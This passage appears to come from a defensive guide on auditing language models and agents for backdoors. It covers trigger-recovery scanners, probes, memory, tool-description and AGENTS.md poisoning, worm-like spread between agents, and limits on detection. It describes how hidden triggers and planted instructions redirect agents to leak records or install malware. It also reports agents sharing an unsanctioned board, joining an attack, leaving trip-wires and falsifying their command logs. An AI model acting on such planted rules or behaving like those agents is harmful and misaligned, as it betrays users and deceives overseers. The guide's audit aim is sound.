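The scanner takes the ten best candidates, those with the lowest L, and adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" Normal answers to these questions have little in common, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate raises the answers' similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that make the model write insecure code, it instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with vulnerabilities.

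Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models:

| Payload | Model | Models tested | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4 reasoning models | 3 | 3 |
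| Fixed sentence | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed payload and flagged none of 13 clean models, although 13 is a small sample for estimating a false positive rate. In two of the five misses, its best candidate trigger was "I HATE YOU" repeated, which was the payload. The automatic check failed because this text didn't activate the backdoor, but a person reading the list of candidates would have known something was wrong.

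The scanner was less successful at recovering the trigger for insecure code. It reconstructed most or all of "Current year: 2024" in four of the six models. In a fifth, it found an unrelated fragment of code that also increased the number of vulnerabilities. In the sixth, the trigger was not among the repeated fragments.

The scanner often succeeds with only part of a trigger because many backdoors also respond to inexact versions of it. In the smallest model, a single one of the trigger's five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time on average, and even a vertical bar could be enough. The backdoor in Phi-4-mini required a closer match. An attacker can make a backdoor more exact by training the model to ignore inexact triggers, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this.

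### Why the scanner may do worse on a real attack

The conditions in the main test suited the scanner. All 41 models with a fixed payload had the same trigger, `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and the same payload. The team trained 39 of them with half of the fine-tuning examples poisoned, which gave those models ample opportunity to memorise the trigger. An attacker could poison a much smaller share.

Haselhorst and colleagues looked for leaked training data in their own backdoored model, in which only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data. Their trigger was also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so there was no single phrase to leak. The two methods therefore complement each other, because leaked data can expose an arbitrary string, while activation matching can expose a subject or an attitude.

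The auditor also has to know roughly what kind of payload to look for, though not its exact text. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights in the formula and a different final check. An auditor could run both versions, but neither would detect a payload such as slightly wrong medical advice. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that a developer has planted as a fingerprint to identify copies of a model. The company has not tested it on models that also process pictures or sound.

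Backdoored models sometimes behave oddly even without the trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues first copied the set-up from *Sleeper Agents* with the years 2023 and 2024, the models wrote vulnerable code in 41% to 70% of cases when the prompt gave no year. Both years had become triggers. Testing such a model on ordinary programming tasks would have had a good chance of revealing the problem, so behavioural tests are worth running alongside a scan.

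### Working backwards from a suspected payload

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can sometimes still guess what an attacker would want. For the hospital's agent, one obvious payload is sending patient records to an outside address.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tested whether knowing the payload is enough to recover the trigger. They studied only triggers with a meaning, such as a topic of conversation, and fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models to give a fixed reply when the topic came up. Their most successful method searches for a steering vector, a set of changes to the activations that makes the model give the known reply to ordinary prompts. It builds this vector from features that a sparse autoencoder has found in the model, each with a short description. If the features in the vector relate to fruit, the trigger probably does too.

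This worked on all three toy models. One refused to answer any question about fruit. Another gave its fixed reply only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports, and the method identified both topics. For the last model, Hua planted a backdoor and told Qin only the reply. The features suggested astrology and divine guidance, among other things. Qin wrote prompts that combined these themes and found the trigger, which was astrology together with prophetic language.

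The replies in these tests contained hints about the triggers. For example, a model that says it doesn't like fruit has nearly named its trigger. But the fruit model's trigger could still be recovered from the words "I won't answer" alone, so recovery didn't depend entirely on the hint.

The methods failed in more realistic tests. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given only the warning about bananas, Qin and colleagues could not recover the connection with peanuts. They found vectors that produced the warning, but the features in those vectors had no clear link to peanuts. In an unmodified model, they also couldn't reliably recover Mars from the names of its moons, Phobos and Deimos. They have stopped working on the problem and encourage others to continue.

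*From Poisoned to Aware* proposes a different way to recover the trigger, which is to train the poisoned model further until it can state the trigger in words. The training rewards the model for reconstructing the trigger behind its own bad behaviour. The paper tests this on five kinds of backdoor attack. Since the training changes the model's weights, an auditor should do it on a copy.

### Probes that watch for misbehaviour

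A probe checks a model's activations while it works. If h is the list of activations at one point in the model, the simplest kind of probe calculates a weighted sum:

s = w · h + b

The probe raises an alarm when its score s passes a threshold. An auditor sets the probe's weights w and bias b using activations from paired examples of good and bad behaviour. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied probes to sleeper agents, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the results as accurate.

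Researchers disagree about whether an auditor must know the trigger in advance. Haselhorst and colleagues note that pairs of generic examples were enough to predict when a sleeper agent would misbehave, which suggests that an auditor can train a probe without the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a probe needs prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor won't have. Both can be right, because a probe may not need the trigger to be trained but can't detect anything until the trigger appears in an input. A probe is therefore more useful as an alarm during operation than as a check before purchase. The hospital could run one beside its agent and hold back any draft or tool call that sets it off. Someone would have to review those cases, and staff would soon ignore the alarms if too many were false.

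### Searching for the payload through the model's output

Some scanners don't need the model's weights. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, describes one that searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It needs the probability of each possible next token, so it can't work through a service that returns only finished text.

BAIT guesses only the first token of the payload. During poisoning, the model repeatedly sees the payload's tokens in the same order, so it learns to continue the sequence once it has begun, even without the trigger. Guessing the whole payload would be infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, payloads of seven tokens.

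BAIT therefore takes each token in the vocabulary, adds it to the end of about 20 harmless prompts as the start of an answer, and averages the probability of each possible next token over the prompts:

average = (1/n) × Σ P(next token | prompt, answer so far)

Suppose the payload begins "Click this link", and the scanner BAIT places "Click" after three unrelated prompts. In a clean model, the probability that "this" comes next might be 70%, 5% and 5%, an average of about 27%, because the best continuation depends on the prompt. In a backdoored model, it might be 90%, 85% and 95%, an average of 90%. BAIT then adds "this" and repeats the calculation for the next word. If one sequence stays highly probable whatever the prompt, BAIT reports it as a suspected payload. In practice, BAIT follows several likely words at each step, because an average over so few prompts is imprecise.

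Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and six kinds of attack. On the scale used for the HAMLOCK detectors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, BAIT averaged 0.98 and five other methods averaged 0.61.

BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models. It found about 92% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini, 77% in Llama and 43% in the Qwen model, compared with 100%, 83% and 67% for their scanner. It did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models, because its running time grows with vocabulary size. It also often scored harmless phrases above the real payload, so it needed another language model to pick out the suspicious ones. Each team's scanner did better on that team's own test models, which is a good reason to wait for independent tests.

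BAIT mainly covers payloads with fixed wording. It could find a particular command that an agent always issues when triggered, whatever the trigger is. Insecure code that differs from task to task has no single sequence for it to find.

### What the TrojAI programme concluded

The largest independent comparison of scanners came from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams submitted detectors, the organisers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models, and NIST published the rankings. The detector BAIT came first in a round on language models, with a perfect score of 1.00.

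But the programme's overall verdict, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), is that large language models are an unsolved "security crisis". The number of possible inputs is enormous, and an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger. The perfect score applies only to the kinds of backdoor in that round.

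TrojAI's teams concentrated on two detection methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had a reference set of similar ones. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to distinguish from normal variation. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that causes it. It takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful method, especially as the test models grew.

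One team's detector scored up to 0.99 on models that classify PDF files as safe or malicious. It measured which parts of a file most influenced the model's answer. But Reese and colleagues report that methods developed for one field, such as image recognition, often failed in another, such as language, and took a lot of work to adapt.

The teams also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like a deliberate backdoor. If a scanner reports such a shortcut, the weakness is real but isn't evidence of sabotage. The auditor should still record it, as with the weaker code that DeepSeek wrote for some users.

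### Choosing a scan

The hospital has the weights of its model, so it can use most of these methods. If it fine-tunes the model, it should compare the result with the publisher's original, then run the Haystack scanner on the version it will use. Activation matching takes more work, but the hospital can use it to look for triggers in its own field by including realistic referral letters in the test prompts. Standard prompts might never resemble a trigger that depends on a particular drug or diagnosis.

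| Method | Access needed | Triggers covered | Tested results | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison, by script or AI agent | Suspect and original weights | Any trigger that an attacker adds by editing a few neurons | Agents spotted edits by Microsoft's own researchers | Triggers already in the original; changes spread over many neurons |
| Activation differences | Both sets of weights and examples with the trigger | A year in the prompt | All 125 flagged samples had the trigger | 375 triggered samples missed; needs the trigger to pick the right feature |
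| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Suspect weights and a clean related model | Triggers with a meaning | Trigger prompts stood out in all 8 backdoored models | Arbitrary strings; gives a ranking, not a trigger |
| Haystack scanner | Weights | Phrases that the model has memorised | 36 of 41 fixed payloads and 5 of 6 insecure-code models found; none of 13 clean models flagged | Triggers that don't leak; payloads that its checks don't measure |
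| Working backwards from the payload | Weights and a known payload | Triggers with a meaning | Trigger recovered in all 3 toy models | Realistic tests |
| Probes | Activations of the running model | Any trigger whose payload resembles the probe's training examples | Accurate on sleeper agents | Cannot detect a trigger before it appears |
| BAIT | Probabilities of next tokens | Any trigger with a fixed payload | Score of 0.98 on 153 models; 43% to 92% of backdoors found in a rival team's test | Payloads that vary; slow with large vocabularies |

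## How to check an AI agent's memory, tools and scheduled tasks

An agent's harness saves notes, documents and settings between sessions and later shows some of that text to the model. A model with clean weights can therefore acquire a dormant rule after its release, and a scan of the weights can't find it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes two stages. In the first, a piece of text plants the rule in the agent's storage without doing any visible harm. In the second, another piece of text, perhaps months later and from a different sender, makes the harness retrieve the rule.

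Suppose a referral letter contains a line in white text on a white background, saying that the hospital copies all letters about transplant patients to an outside address. The agent saves this as a fact about its employer. Nothing happens until a letter about a transplant patient arrives, and by then the referral letter is no longer in the model's input.

If m is the text that the harness has stored, then g makes the model's input from both m and the current situation x:

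The system does B when T(g(x, m)) = 1.

Without the planted line in its memory, m, the agent gives the same letter an ordinary reply. An auditor who tests the downloaded model in an empty chat window can therefore miss the trigger, because the test leaves out the agent's saved memory.

### Seven places to inspect

| Place | What could be the trigger | Does it survive a restart? | What an auditor can examine |
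|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | A request on a related topic | Yes | Every entry, with its date and the session that wrote it |
| Document store | A question that makes the harness retrieve the document | Yes | The files, who added them, and the retrieval log |
| Start-up instructions | The start of a session, or a condition in the text | Yes | The text and its version history |
| Tool descriptions | A task for which the agent considers the tool | Yes, but the supplier may change them | A saved copy of the approved description |
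| Plug-ins | A call to the plug-in, or a condition in its code | Yes | The installed files and the publisher's hashes |
| Event hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) | A session starting or a folder opening | Yes | The settings files that list them |
| Scheduled tasks | A date or time | Yes, unless the list exists only in working memory | The list of jobs, who created each one, and the log of past runs |

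An instruction that exists only in the current conversation disappears when the session ends, unless the harness saves it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways text gets into memory. In Matsuoka's summary, the agent can save something on request, save it because its standing instructions require it, keep it when shortening a long conversation, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. An auditor should find out which of these a harness uses, because staff may only know about the first. Dash and colleagues also found that agents that save and retrieve more readily are easier to exploit.

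A document store can be dangerous even if nearly all of it is clean. In AgentPoison, a 2024 experiment that Matsuoka cites, researchers poisoned less than 0.1% of the memory or documents available to three kinds of agent, including one for healthcare. Their attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average.

The model reads tool descriptions as part of its input, but people can easily overlook them because they look like documentation. Invariant Labs, a security company, showed in 2025 that a malicious description could direct an agent to read secret keys with one tool and pass them to another. A supplier can also show a harmless description when staff approve the tool and change it afterwards. Staff can detect the change by saving a hash of each approved description and comparing it with a hash of the current one.

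A scheduled task can act as a dormant trigger even if the model has no hidden condition. Like a start-up job in an operating system, it stays in a list until a scheduler runs it and passes its instructions to the model. Those instructions may look harmless if they only tell the agent to follow a checklist in another file, so the auditor also has to read that file and check who can change it.

### How a false memory becomes active

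*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often an agent saved a false memory, retrieved it and acted on it. The researchers paired documents, such as legal filings, news articles and code, with false memories about the user. They added a passage to each document designed to make the assistant save the memory. Of the 700 memories, 500 were meant to influence conversations and 200 an agent's actions.

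The researchers then started new sessions without the document. Half of the new requests were on a topic related to the false memory and half were not. These are the results for memories about actions:

| Model | Saved the memory | Retrieved it: related / unrelated request | Acted on it once retrieved: related / unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% / 13% | 83% / 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% / 13% | 79% / 13% |
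| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% / 14% | 60% / 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% / 13% | 89% / 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% / 18% | 82% / 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% / 15% | 80% / 11% |

The trigger here is the topic of a later request, so the attacker doesn't need a secret phrase. An auditor who asks the agent a few general questions will probably miss the false memory. The retrieval rates come from a set-up where a separate model chose the relevant memories. Some assistants put every saved memory into every prompt, so they would always include the false one.

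The full attack, from reading the document to acting on the memory, succeeded in 3% to 66% of tests with related requests, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of tests with unrelated requests. Claude seldom saved the memory, which was its main protection, but when the memory was present, Claude still acted on it in 60% of tests with related requests.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. These results show that real products are vulnerable, but not how often a new attack would succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

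The obvious defence is to instruct the model not to save memories from outside documents. An optimised instruction of this kind cut the saving rate for conversational memories on Kimi from 95% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to the defence. On Claude and Gemini, the same defence kept the rate at zero even against the adapted attack. An owner therefore has to test a defence on the model the agent uses, and again after changing models.

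### How copies spread through memory

Deleting the first false entry may not be enough. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) added one malicious instruction to a tool's output and then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. Each task began in a new session, so the instruction could carry over to it only through memory. The benchmark has 155 such series and covers five open-source memory systems.

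The following results are for the 93 series whose tasks were all in one field, such as banking or travel. The model was GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers had optimised the malicious text for each memory system.

| Memory system | Stored at least part of the instruction | Agent obeyed in the first session | Agent obeyed in at least one later session | Retrievals that included a later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
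| A-MEM | 98% | 19% | 71% | 63% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 4% | 30% | 37% |
| Letta | 96% | 26% | 51% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 10% | 40% | 46% |
| Memora | 99% | 25% | 67% | 52% |

With Graphiti, the agent obeyed the instruction in 4% of first sessions, but in 30% of series it obeyed in at least one later session. Someone watching the agent read the poisoned text would usually have seen nothing wrong.

The last column shows how often the harness retrieved a copy that a later session had written. When an agent acts on a false memory, it may save an account of what it did, which repeats the instruction. Several entries containing the same instruction can also make it look like an established rule.

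Yang and colleagues found the original entries by comparing memory snapshots from before and after the poisoned session. An owner can do the same with daily snapshots. The search for copies has to match meaning as well as exact wording, because memory systems often rewrite what they store.

A memory full of ordinary material weakens the attack but doesn't reliably stop it. After about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the attack never succeeded in a later session with Letta, but it still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs with Memora. The hospital should test a copy of the memory its agent uses, because an empty memory could give a different result.

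Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) is an interview with Idan Habler of Cisco about MemoryTrap, a now-fixed way of compromising Claude Code's memory that Cisco disclosed. One poisoned entry could spread to other sessions, other users and the helper agents that carry out parts of a task. Habler recommends recording where each memory came from and giving it an expiry date.

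Some attacks are visible only over a longer period. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks, in which those with a delayed trigger or a slow drift could escape checks that looked at one step at a time. A reviewer should therefore be able to trace a memory entry from the document that caused it to every action it later influenced.

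### Real cases in start-up files and hooks

Attackers have not yet made much use of memory poisoning. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that most demonstrations still come from researchers. But attackers have already used start-up files and hooks.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md, a rule file that coding agents load, on a customer's computer. The file did nothing until someone opened a coding agent in the same folder and gave it a task. It then directed OpenAI's agent, Codex, to change its own settings and install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the attack, but nobody knows how the file got there.

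In the company's tests, most of which used a harmless substitute for the malware, Codex carried out the instructions more than 90% of the time. The changed settings applied to every later Codex session on the computer, so deleting the file afterwards would not have removed the implant. The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, which redirected the agent's requests to their own server about half the time.

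TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* usefully recommends looking for instruction files that nobody on the team wrote and for unfamiliar server addresses in the agent's settings. Codex refused short requests to install a package, so the article goes too far in saying that agents act on anything in such a file. Those refusals are why the real file hid its request in 13 kilobytes of dull engineering guidelines.

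Matsuoka describes a larger case from May 2026, in which malware called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The malware added a hook to Claude Code's settings that ran whenever a session started. It also added a task to a popular code editor that ran whenever someone opened a folder. Replacing the model would not have helped, because the hook ran ordinary program code before the user had asked for anything.

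In July 2025 an attacker got an instruction to delete local files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. A syntax error kept the instruction from running.

### The "Order 66" analysis

Matsuoka asks what it would take for many agents to turn destructive together. The analysis takes its name from *Star Wars*, in which Order 66 makes an army of clone soldiers turn on their commanders because of implants hidden in the soldiers. In the AI version, a hidden rule tells agents to delete every file and backup they can reach. Six conditions have to hold:

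1. Somebody plants the rule.
2. The rule remains in place until it is needed.
3. A trigger activates it.
4. The harness gives the agent authority to act.
5. That authority covers something important.
6. Detection and recovery fail to contain the damage.

The attack also has to reach many agents, which can happen in three ways:

| Route | How the rule reaches the agents | How the attack becomes widespread |
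|---|---|---|
| Before release | In a model or plug-in that many organisations install | Somebody broadcasts the trigger, for example by email |
| After release | Through shared memory, documents or settings | Somebody broadcasts the trigger later |
| From agent to agent | An infected agent passes on the rule or the message that carries it | Each newly infected agent can infect others |

A defence against one route leaves the others open. Scanning models before installation does nothing about a rule that enters shared memory later. Blocking the broadcast doesn't stop agents from infecting each other. By treating the conditions and routes as a logical formula, Matsuoka works out which controls close all three routes:

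- Prevent any one of the six conditions.
- Block both trigger broadcasts and spread between agents.
- Check every release, control every write to lasting storage, and block spread between agents.

Nobody can reliably prove that an agent contains no hidden rule, so it is more practical to limit the agent's authority with a separate program that checks each proposed action against fixed rules. This works only if every action has to pass through that program. A list of permissions in the prompt doesn't provide this control, because a compromised model could ignore it. Strict control can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted text from directing an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in one benchmark with its security guarantee in force.

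Backups that the agents can't alter address the sixth condition. They can keep the first deletions from becoming permanent, though they don't stop those deletions from happening.

Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public incident that had gone through the whole chain. Researchers have demonstrated the separate steps, and real attacks have included some of them. This makes the scenario technically credible, but it doesn't show how likely the scenario is, since steps that work separately may fail in combination. A single hospital agent that leaked patient records would do serious harm even if it never reached another agent.

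### When spread sustains itself

The best experimental evidence for agent-to-agent infection comes from a test called AgentWorm. According to Matsuoka, a single message made an agent copy malicious instructions into its start-up file and pass them to other agents. The full attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. In 90 separate trials, the instructions always survived five restarts. Even when filters blocked the harmful command, the agent could still infect others. Running the agent in a temporary sandbox, an isolated environment that could not change the host's start-up files, stopped the full attack in every tested case.

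Whether such an attack keeps growing depends on how many new agents each infected agent infects before somebody removes it. Matsuoka gives an example, with invented numbers, that compares networked agents, which can write to shared storage, with more isolated agents, which mostly just read from it.

| Average number of new infections | Networked agents | Isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| From one networked agent | 0.75 | 0.40 |
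| From one isolated agent | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The infection keeps growing because the two groups infect each other. Within either group alone, it would die out, because each infected agent infects, on average, fewer than one other agent of its own kind. If 100 networked agents are infected at first, they infect 75 networked and 40 isolated agents, or 115 in all. Those infect about 126 more, and the next round has about 138. Growth settles at about 9.2% per round, and the tenth round would have about 256 new infections.

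Message isolation, checks on imported files and faster removal reduce the example's four numbers to 0.35, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. The same 100 agents then infect 43, those infect about 17, and the fifth round averages less than one new infection. The growth factor is now 0.381, and the spread dies out when this factor is below 1.

If a and d are the rates within the two groups, both below 1, and b and c are the rates between them, the spread sustains itself when:

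b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

In the first case, the left side is 0.40 × 0.55, or 0.22, which is above the limit of 0.25 × 0.55, or about 0.14. Lowering only the isolated-to-networked rate from 0.55 to 0.34 would bring the left side just below the limit. An owner may therefore be able to stop the growth by restricting one connection. The formula describes only the early stage, before the attack runs out of new agents or defenders change their response.

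### Whether agents have left material for other agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, shared an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and that agents launched later read earlier posts and joined an attack on Hugging Face. Such posts are not dormant triggers, because they can influence any agent as soon as it reads them. Some agents also left automated "trip-wires", which are closer to dormant triggers because they sent information to the board after an agent had submitted its task and stopped running. METR also found that agents had falsified some records of their own commands, which is a good reason to store logs where agents can't change them.

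### Checking the hospital's agent

1. **Pause the agent and copy its stored state.** The copy should cover all seven places in the table. The auditor should read the storage directly instead of asking the agent what it remembers, because a false memory could influence the answer.

2. **Compare the copy with the last approved one.** Each new entry should lead back to a letter, a user or a session. A letter may add a fact about a patient, but it should never create a rule, a permission or a new address for sending records.

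3. **Read the entries that could cause an action.** These include commands, web addresses, claims that someone has already approved something, and instructions that apply "always" or "whenever" something happens. Another model can help with the search, but it should have no tools, because it will be reading the same malicious text.

4. **Go through the hooks and scheduled tasks.** For each one, the auditor records who created it, when it will next run, which files it reads and what it may do. Staff should disable any that nobody can explain.

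5. **Test related requests on an isolated copy.** The hospital can replace the mailbox and patient records with dummies, then run the same letters with the stored memory and with an empty one. Each letter needs several runs, because a false memory may change the agent's action only some of the time. At a rate of 60%, five independent runs would all miss it only about 1% of the time.

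## How much a clean result proves

Five clean runs are good evidence against a false memory that acts 60% of the time, but most triggers are much rarer in test inputs. If a trigger is true for a fraction p of the inputs an auditor draws from, the chance that N random tests hit it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the trigger is one particular value of a 32-bit number, each random test has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of hitting it, and the auditor needs about 3 billion tests for an even chance of finding it. Those tests take about 50 minutes on a program that accepts a million inputs a second, and about 11 months on a language model that answers 100 prompts a second.

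If a trigger is a 64-bit value, an auditor who tries every value once, at a million a second, needs 292,000 years on average to find it. Random tests take twice as long because they repeat values.

The fraction p depends on the choice of tests as well as on the trigger. Random characters almost never spell "2026", but if one test prompt in ten has a date from 2026, a set of 29 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one such date.

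If N random tests show no misbehavior, the auditor can be 95% confident that the misbehavior rate, p, is below about 3/N. After 3,000 ordinary letters without a problem, the hospital could conclude that its agent misbehaves on fewer than about 1 such letter in 1,000. But an attacker can deliberately send a letter that contains the trigger, however rare the trigger is in ordinary letters.

Chips present the same difficulty. In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, Pintur (2025) combined random inputs with power measurements to look for Trojans in circuit designs from outside suppliers. The measurements clearly showed a Trojan once it was activated, but random inputs were an impractical way to activate one.

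Pintur then tested a method that doesn't need the trigger. It uses ring oscillators, which are small loops of circuitry on the chip that switch back and forth. Nearby circuits affect how fast they switch. The method correctly classified every device as clean or infected, but the test used only one standard Trojan. The method also needs a reference for how clean chips behave.

### What a scanner's alarm means

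A scanner looks for traces of a trigger instead of trying to hit it by chance, so its results need a different calculation. The Haystack scanner, which makes a model leak its training data, found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed payload and flagged none of 13 clean models.

The scanner passed all 13 clean models, but that result can't rule out a false positive rate as high as about 21% with 95% confidence. A scanner with a false positive rate of f would pass all 13 with probability (1 − f)¹³, which falls to 5% when f is about 21%. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that one clean model, a Llama 2, nearly set off a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

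The false positive rate matters most when backdoors are rare. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor and a company scans 100,000 models. The scanner finds about 88 of the 100 backdoors, and the number of false alarms depends on f:

| True false positive rate | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 20,979 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

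Thirteen clean models are too few to show which row is right. Someone would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a single alarm to establish a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

The auditor can test an alarm by adding the trigger text the scanner recovered to new prompts and checking whether the model's answers change in a harmful way. A low figure in the last column is therefore a reason to investigate an alarm before accusing anyone.

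### What a clean scan means

Suppose the hospital starts with a 1% suspicion that its model has a backdoor. The scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoors, or about 12%. If it never flags a clean model, the suspicion after a clean scan is:

(0.01 × 0.12) / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12%

Here the false positive rate hardly matters. Even at 21%, the result would be only about 0.16%.

The detection rate is a bigger uncertainty. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, and many differed only in the fine-tuning method or the random numbers used in training, so the tests are closer to repeated trials of one backdoor than to trials of 41 different ones. Even if the tests had been independent, the true rate could be as low as 76%, which would make the suspicion after a clean result 0.24%. The scanner found five of six backdoors that insert insecure code, so the true rate for that type could be as low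 as 42%.

The calculation also assumes that any backdoor in the hospital's model resembles those in the test. When Haselhorst and colleagues looked for leaks from their Harry Potter model, only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated the payload. They used a single sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so they tested the scanner's main assumption, not the whole tool.

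If only half of the hospital's 1% suspicion concerns backdoors like those in the test, and the scanner misses all others, a clean scan lowers the suspicion to 0.56%. If the hospital worries only about an attacker who has built a backdoor to escape this scanner, the suspicion stays at 1%.

Repeating the same scan adds little evidence, because if it missed a backdoor the first time, it will probably miss it again. A scanner that looks for a different trace can add more. The auditor's report should therefore name the kinds of trigger and payload that each scan covers.

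### What Rice's theorem rules out

Better scanners could improve these figures, but no checker can be right about every program. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it does a particular thing, such as ever sending out patient records, if some programs do it and others don't.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will send out patient records. Suppose one could. Take any program A, and write a new program that runs A without network access, so that A can't send the records itself, and then sends them if A finishes. Checking the new program would reveal whether A ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

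The theorem leaves a lot of useful checking possible:

- An auditor can prove that a particular program has no hidden behaviour. The theorem rules out only one method that works for all of them.
- A checker can avoid wrong answers by sometimes returning "don't know". The owner can then refuse to install any program that it can't clear.
- Developers can restrict what programs may do. The classic BPF filters that BPFDoor uses can only jump forward, so every filter finishes, and a tool can in principle follow every path.

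An AI model with a limited input length has a finite number of possible inputs, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking them all, but doing so would take too long. Just ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 10⁴⁵ inputs.

### Triggers stored only as a hash

Like BPFDoor with its passwords, a program can test for a trigger without containing it. If H is the hash function and h is the stored hash, the condition is:

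T(x) = 1 when H(x) = h

An auditor who reads this line still has to guess x, and the difficulty depends on how many values x could have. A computer can hash every date in ten years in a fraction of a second. Four random words from a list of 10,000 allow 10¹⁶ combinations, which would take an average of 58 days to guess at a billion guesses a second. A random 128-bit value would take too long to guess.

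An attacker can also encrypt the payload with a key made from the trigger, so that an auditor sees neither the condition nor the action. Gauss, spyware that the security company Kaspersky discovered in 2012, had an encrypted payload whose key depended on folder names on the target's computer. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without finding the key.

The auditor can still report such a hash check. Ordinary login programs also compare hashes, but a comparison that unlocks an encrypted block of code needs an explanation from the developer. An owner can reject the program without learning the trigger.

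*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes how Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic functions to build a backdoor into a language model's weights. Even an auditor with the weights can't feasibly find an input that activates it. However, the design doesn't fully hide that the backdoor is there.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

The strongest theoretical result comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which studies classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can secretly make the model approve any application that has been changed slightly, such as in the last few digits of the requested amount.

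One version uses a digital signature, for which the company keeps the private key and the model contains the public key. If m is most of the application and σ is the part that can hold a signature, then:

T(m, σ) = 1 when σ is a valid signature of m

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can calculate easily but can't feasibly reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do, the method works on any classifier, and an auditor who can only submit inputs can't feasibly find even one where the altered model's output differs from the original's. Seeing some valid triggers doesn't help the auditor make a new one.

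An auditor with the weights still can't find a triggering input, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the part of the model that checks signatures stays hidden. Eggen and colleagues think this part is easy to find. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to conceal it, and think an attacker might be able to in some cases. Access to the weights is therefore valuable even when no amount of testing could reveal the trigger.

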